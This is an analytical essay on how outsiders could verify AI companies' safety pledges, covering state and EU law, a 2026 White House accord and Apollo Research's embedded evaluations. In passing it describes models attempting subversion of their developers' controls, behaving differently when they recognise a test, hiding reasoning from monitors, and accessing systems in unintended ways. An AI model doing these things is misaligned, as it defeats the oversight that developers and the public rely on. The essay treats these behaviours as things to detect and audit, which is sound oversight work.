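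Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the earlier policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to conclude that its models did not have the capabilities in question. He did not believe that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But his account shows a weakness in any conditional promise when the operator itself judges whether the condition has been met. Without outside confirmation, a company's claim that the condition has not been met is less credible the more the company would lose by admitting otherwise.

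Anthropic announced the change openly, and anyone who compares its conduct only with its current policy will find no breach. To show readers what happened, a record has to keep the old promise and the date the company withdrew it. Watchtower and the AI Safety Index both do some of this. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers thought such changes had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

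Version 3.0 relies instead on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models, and on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets rather than firm commitments and says it will grade its own progress, so missing one would lower that grade but not break a promise. METR and SecureBio have examined parts of the risk reports, but no outside body appears to have published a finding on whether Anthropic has met its roadmap goals. In a two-party register, only the company's column would be filled in for the roadmap.

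Just before California's AI safety law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On her account, Anthropic's detailed promises are voluntary and its legally enforceable ones are vague. A company has a motive to arrange things this way, since a detailed legal document gives prosecutors more to use against it. Anyone checking Anthropic's pledges therefore needs to know which document each one comes from.

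### What the law requires

#### California

California's law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. For example, xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) states that it complies with the law. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but xAI could face a penalty if the statement is misleading. This legal risk makes the statement more like a plant owner's letter to the NRC than a press release.

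The state largely lets each company decide what its framework contains. Johnston summed up the law as requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, considers this freedom arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. But it also lets a company reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

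SB 53 does not require an independent check that a company has followed its framework. California's attorney general enforces the law. After the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the public could not tell whether anyone with legal powers was looking into the accusation.

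The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher considers this too low to deter companies as large as Anthropic, citing a report that its revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. A penalty could still hurt a company's reputation, and several violations would cost more.

#### New York and Illinois

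New York's RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Gallagher criticizes both this act and California's law for leaving the substance of the frameworks and their verification to the companies.

Illinois's law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits from 2028. These would give Illinois a regular outside check on whether each developer did what it said, which California lacks. How much the audits add will depend on how independent the auditors are.

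Gallagher doubts that audits alone would achieve much. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company wrote the framework to be easy to pass. She would prefer companies to be audited against standards written by somebody else, as in financial accounting. Her objection applies to any check against a weak promise, however honestly it is done. But an audit would have been useful in the Google case, where outsiders did not know which model the company had evaluated.

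These state laws may not last. In March 2026, the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, and it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. The accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to have a policy for managing severe risks since August 2025. A developer can show that it complies by signing and following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

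Unlike California, the EU has a specialised regulator for these models, the European Commission's AI Office. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the code send the office their frameworks and reports on individual models. The office can demand further information and evaluate a model itself. It could check whether a company has kept a particular promise, but the law does not require it to check every promise or publish the results.

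Much of what developers send to the AI Office can also stay confidential. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from Mistral, the only European company in its index, and recommended that it publish one. This does not necessarily break EU law, because the code asks companies to publish a summary of their framework only where that is necessary to deal with the risks. The AI Office could have a company's full framework, and form an opinion on whether the company follows it, without the public seeing either.

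## Whether two-party records could make AI pledges checkable

Outsiders could use a two-party register to check an AI developer's pledges if four things are true:

1. Someone can write acceptance criteria for the pledges.
2. An outside body can see enough of the company to judge whether it has met them.
3. That body can publish its finding without giving away the company's secrets.
4. Readers have good reason to rely on the finding.

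The argument needs all four premises. Without a criterion, the outside body has nothing definite to confirm, and if it cannot publish, the public learns nothing from its check, however good. But the premises can hold for one pledge and fail for another. A promise to hire an auditor satisfies all four fairly easily, but at least the second and fourth are hard to satisfy for a promise that models will never break into other people's computers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains both kinds of promise, and some of them now have due dates.

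### The accord and its first deadlines

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

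- internal controls that monitor what the company's models can do and whether they are aligned, and that ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the controls from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

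The White House's AI task force set deadlines when it met the companies on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the dates cover "four central goals" of the accord. CNA quotes much of the White House's statement. Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and to aim for a meeting of the board committee. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the part about announcing technical controls at greater length than CNA does. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its wording agrees with CNA's where the two overlap.

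Semafor's four goals become five if the team and the auditor are counted separately. A register should list them separately, because a company could easily do one and not the other.

### Acceptance criteria for the accord

An outside body could confirm all five milestones from documents, such as a contract, a staff list or the minutes of a meeting, once the two sides have agreed what the words mean. "Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" is loosely worded. In September, the companies had promised to work with an independent auditor *or evaluator* that would assess whether their controls "are operating as intended", but the December wording omits these details. A company could sign a contract with a consultancy on 31 December, before agreeing what the consultants may see, and plausibly claim that it had met the milestone. METR and Transluce, however, take no payment for their assessments,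 so a strict reader could say that a company working only with them had not hired anyone.

One solution is to combine the December deadline with the September job description. Under such a criterion, a company would have met the milestone when

- it had signed an agreement with a named outside organisation;
- the agreement gave that organisation the task of assessing the company's controls, and listed the systems it could examine;
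- the company had disclosed any other business between the two;
- the work had a start date.

The milestone on "minimum internal standards" is harder, because the published wording gives no minimum. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may supply one themselves. But six competitors will probably choose a minimum they all already meet, and an outside body could then confirm every company's entry and learn very little. A more demanding criterion would require a written standard that lists every model in use, including those the company runs only internally. For each model, the standard would specify the monitoring system, the behaviour that sets off an alarm and the time staff have to respond.

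The promise that models will not access other systems in unintended ways can never be marked complete. Mascellino notes that three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents of this kind. Another incident would show that a company had broken the promise, but a month without one would not complete it. The register would have to treat the promise as a standing duty, with an entry such as "no known breach as of 31 January" and a date for the next check.

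Companies may respond to close checking by promising less or more vaguely. The accord offers some support for this worry. In September, the companies promised to designate a board committee to oversee the controls. In December, according to the White House, each said it would "aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose committee never met could say that it had tried. The softer wording may be reasonable, since a first milestone can cover less than the whole promise. The companies also used it when no public register of this kind existed, which suggests that they have other reasons to be vague.

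A register can make vague promises easier to spot. If it keeps both versions of a promise, readers can see what changed between them. If it marks a promise as "no criterion agreed", the company can't count that promise as completed. But companies that make precise promises, as xAI did with its honesty threshold, will still take more risk than companies that don't. Where pledges are voluntary, a company can also shorten its list.

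### OpenAI's page of a sample register

The accord binds each company separately, so each needs its own page. OpenAI's page in early December 2026 might look like this. "Unknown" means that no public statement or finding supports an entry.

| Exact wording | Due date | Company claim | Outside finding | Evidence | Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "form an internal team" | 31 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | In September: "empower an internal team" to check the controls |
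| "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" | 31 December 2026 | Under way. On 16 November, OpenAI said that its outside assessments "support" its commitments under the accord | Unknown | Announcements by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce | In September: "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" |
| announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" | 31 December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | In September: "implement robust internal controls" |
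| "having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" | 31 January 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | In September: "implement robust internal controls" |
| "aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | In September: designate a committee to "oversee and receive reports" |

OpenAI may well already have an internal team of this kind, and none of the dates had passed, so the unknown entries don't reflect badly on the company.

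The second row comes closest to a completion claim. When OpenAI named its four assessors, it wrote that their work supported its commitments under the accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", as ITPro reports. This is weaker than saying the commitment is complete, and OpenAI wrote it more than two weeks before the milestone existed. Apollo Research and Transluce have each announced their agreements with OpenAI, which is good evidence that the agreements exist, but neither announcement is a finding that OpenAI has done what it promised under the accord. Mowshowitz considers it "plausibly true" that OpenAI is living up to the accord, but he is a commentator working from published documents, so his view doesn't belong in the outside body's column.

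Before anyone could fill in the last row, the two parties would have to decide whether OpenAI's existing Safety and Security Committee counts as a committee of the company's "board", since it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. They would also have to decide whether its members are independent enough.

With six signatories and five milestones, the full register would have 30 rows. Anthropic's page could name Faculty and METR in the auditor's row. Anthropic chose Faculty 11 days before it signed the accord, but the choice should probably still count towards its promise, since the accord calls for a continuing arrangement and not necessarily a new one. By contrast, the NTSB refused to credit the FAA for a broadcast that predated its recommendation. Every claim for Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia would start as unknown. The register would also have to identify which company is responsible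 for each promise. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but CNA lists SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting.

### Who would confirm the milestones

Under the four layers and the December milestones, no one is responsible for confirming that a company has met its deadlines. The external auditor's job is to assess the company's controls, and it would be a poor judge of whether its own appointment met the accord's terms. The board committee is supposed to review the company's compliance, but it is part of the company, so its conclusion would be the company's own completion claim.

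The task force that agreed the dates is the natural candidate to confirm completion. It formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The reported parts of its December statement do not mention whether the charter makes it responsible for this. The work would be light, because it would need only a few documents from each company. The task force could publish 30 short findings in February.

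Checking whether the controls work is a much larger job, and the accord leaves it to auditors the companies choose. The government has not appointed a common auditor or specified a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six auditors might therefore use six different methods, so a reader could not assume that "confirmed" meant the same thing on two companies' pages.

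### What the outside body would have to see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the most serious dangers may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company runs it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo was seeking work as an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The second reason is still hard to dispute, because testing a model cannot reveal whether the company has left one of its servers unmonitored.

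A register should record how much access the outside body had. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels* for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system with limited access, much like the outside evaluations that companies already arrange. At levels 2 and 3, auditors see progressively more and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

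The OpenAI pilots probably belong near the bottom of this scale, since they run for fixed periods and cover selected models. That level of access would be enough for some pledges. An auditor with level 1 access can confirm that a company has written a standard, but would need much more access to confirm that the company applies it to every model it runs. The outside body's entry could therefore record the level of access, as in "confirmed, level 1", and the acceptance criterion could state the level required.

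Apollo has also proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This suits a two-party register well, because the company must commit to a statement before anyone checks it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that Apollo thinks developers must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. All four concern *subversion*, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. OpenAI and Apollo adopted versions of these claims for their pilot, as Mowshowitz quotes them. The second and third columns below follow from the wording of the claims and are not Apollo's own.

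| Claim in the pilot | What could falsify it | What a clean result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training records in which a model earned a reward for evading oversight | Incentives in records that nobody examined |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion | One test in which the model attempts it | Whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test |
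| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt in the company's logs | Attempts in other models or periods, or ones that reviewers missed |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A known attempt that left no trace in the model's written reasoning | Attempts that nobody knows about |

In each row, a single piece of evidence could falsify the claim, but no manageable amount could fully verify it. Suppose a company's models produced ten million records of internal use, and evaluators read 10,000 chosen at random without finding an attempt at subversion. By a common rule of thumb, the highest rate of attempts consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is three divided by the sample size. Here that is 3 in 10,000, so as many as 3,000 of the ten million records could contain an attempt. Automated monitors could read all of them, but would help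 only if they could detect subversion. The third claim therefore depends heavily on the fourth, and an outside body that confirmed the third without the fourth would have established rather little.

Small changes of wording matter here too. The fourth claim in Apollo's original list was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but in the pilot it is that such reasoning would be "detectable". The second version would still be true if a model wrote out a plan in plain English and no monitor read it. The difference may not be deliberate, since OpenAI also says that Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour. But the two versions need different evidence, so a register should print the one that the evaluator tested.

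The second premise therefore holds for pledges about documents and procedures whenever the company opens its files to an outside body. For pledges about how models behave, that body can usually report at most that it looked in certain places, with a certain level of access, and found no violations.

### Few evaluators, and models that keep changing

Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking the four claims at OpenAI for a limited set of models. That is 24 person-months, or about six per claim. If all six signatories made the same claims and each company took as much work to check, one round would need 144 person-months. Checking all six companies at once would take 36 people with unusual skills.

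To protect trade secrets, companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This could make the shortage worse. Evaluations are also getting more expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several AI agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Evaluators must also examine everything an agent did, not only its final answer, because it may have taken a shortcut.

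The shortage of specialists is a reason to divide the work by difficulty. Clerks at the task force could confirm that a contract exists, leaving specialists free to check a sample of the claims that need their expertise. Most of a company's technical pledges would still go unconfirmed for long periods, and the register should show them as unexamined.

Speed is a harder problem. A company may release a model's successor before evaluators have finished with the model, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after upgrading Deep Think. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should expire when the system changes. Unlike reopening, expiry doesn't require anyone to show that the original finding was wrong, because the finding was about a system the company no longer uses.

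The outside body would list the conditions on which each finding depends, so that the finding expires when one of them changes. A finding that a monitoring system catches most attempts at subversion might depend on the model it monitors, where it runs and its alarm threshold. If the company replaced the model, the entry would change from "confirmed" to "confirmed for an earlier version" until someone checked again. A finding that a board committee met on 20 January has no such conditions, so it would never expire.

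The list of changes that end a finding needs careful drafting. If every minor update counted, nearly all the entries would be out of date and readers would stop paying attention. If only "meaningful" changes counted, the company would decide what was meaningful, as Google did with Deep Think. Simple triggers, such as any new round of training, combined with a fixed expiry date for each finding, would leave less room for argument.

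Letting findings expire doesn't speed up reviews, so if a company updates its models every few weeks and a review takes four months, the register will usually have no current finding on the newest model. Evaluators could reduce this problem by checking things that change slowly, such as who receives an alarm and who has the authority to stop a training run. They could also repeat a small set of tests on each new version and save the full review for larger changes. Otherwise, the register should list a new model as "not yet checked", and a company that objected could wait for the check before releasing the model.

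### Publishing a finding without the secrets behind it

To explain a risk, an evaluator may need the information that a company most wants to protect. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The companies and their evaluators have agreed on different terms for settling such arguments. A register entry needs much less information than a full report, though. It can consist of the pledge, the criterion, a finding of "met" or "not met", the evaluator's name, the level of access and the date.

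Almost none of this is sensitive for the accord's milestones. A company reveals nothing of commercial value by naming its auditor or giving the date its committee met. For technical pledges, the evidence could stay inside the company while the finding became public, much as happened at Vogtle. That works if readers trust the body that saw the evidence, so meeting the third premise this way makes the argument rely more on the fourth.

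Sometimes the finding itself is sensitive. If a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model can do a certain kind of dangerous work, an outside body that publicly confirmed the condition had been met would reveal to competitors what an unreleased model could do. A short delay in publishing would then be reasonable. To guard against later changes, the evaluator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full report on the day it finished. The fingerprint is a string of characters that reveals nothing useful about the text but would be completely different if anyone changed a single letter. When the report came out, readers could confirm that it was the original, though not that it was correct.

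Unfavourable findings may also go unpublished. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish their findings. If a company can decide afterwards which findings to release, readers will see mostly favourable ones. The register could prevent this by listing every pledge at the start, with a date for the outside body's finding as well as for the company's work. After that date, the register would show a missing finding as overdue, and although it would not explain why, readers would know to ask.

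The third premise is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems from the arguments over redaction. A company can protect nearly all of its secrets and still let an outsider publish a finding that a commitment was not met, though it may not agree to do so.

### Reasons to rely on a finding

A reader first needs to know whether anyone outside the company has made a finding. In October 2026, CNA reported that OpenAI said it had fixed flaws found by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, but that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes. A two-party register would show OpenAI's claim of completion as unconfirmed, whereas a headline might state only that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

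A finding's value depends on the evaluator's independence and on whether the tests can support the conclusion. Evaluators have doubts about the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively, and that multi-agent systems add more sources of variation. The companies also told NPR that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that models always behave as people intend. They have a commercial reason to claim the opposite, so the admission is fairly strong evidence.

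The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took a similar view in its earlier paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Staff judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but listed verifying companies' claims among the main benefits of outside evaluation. These positions are consistent because certifying a model as safe would require predicting its behaviour in situations nobody has tried, while verifying a claim may only require establishing what the company did. Auditors in other industries have long experience of that kind of checking.

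The fourth premise therefore holds best for statements about a company's conduct, such as whether it ran a promised test before releasing a model or whether its monitoring was on in August. It holds less well for statements about a model's future behavior, and a register cannot make those statements more reliable than the tests that support them.

A label such as "closed" could hide this difference. Many readers will look only at the label or the total, and a company's publicists will quote the total. By February 2027, OpenAI could have closed all five of its entries under the accord: forming a team, hiring an auditor, announcing a roadmap, writing a standard and holding a meeting. A reader might conclude that its models were under control, but none of the five milestones requires anyone to show that even one control works.

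A plainer label than "closed" would help, such as "auditor hired, contract seen by the task force, 31 December 2026", which is hard to mistake for a statement about safety. The register could also list promises to prepare separately from promises about results, and give no combined total. All five milestones on OpenAI's page would be promises to prepare. The first result due would be the auditor's assessment of whether the controls "are operating as intended", which would be listed without a date.
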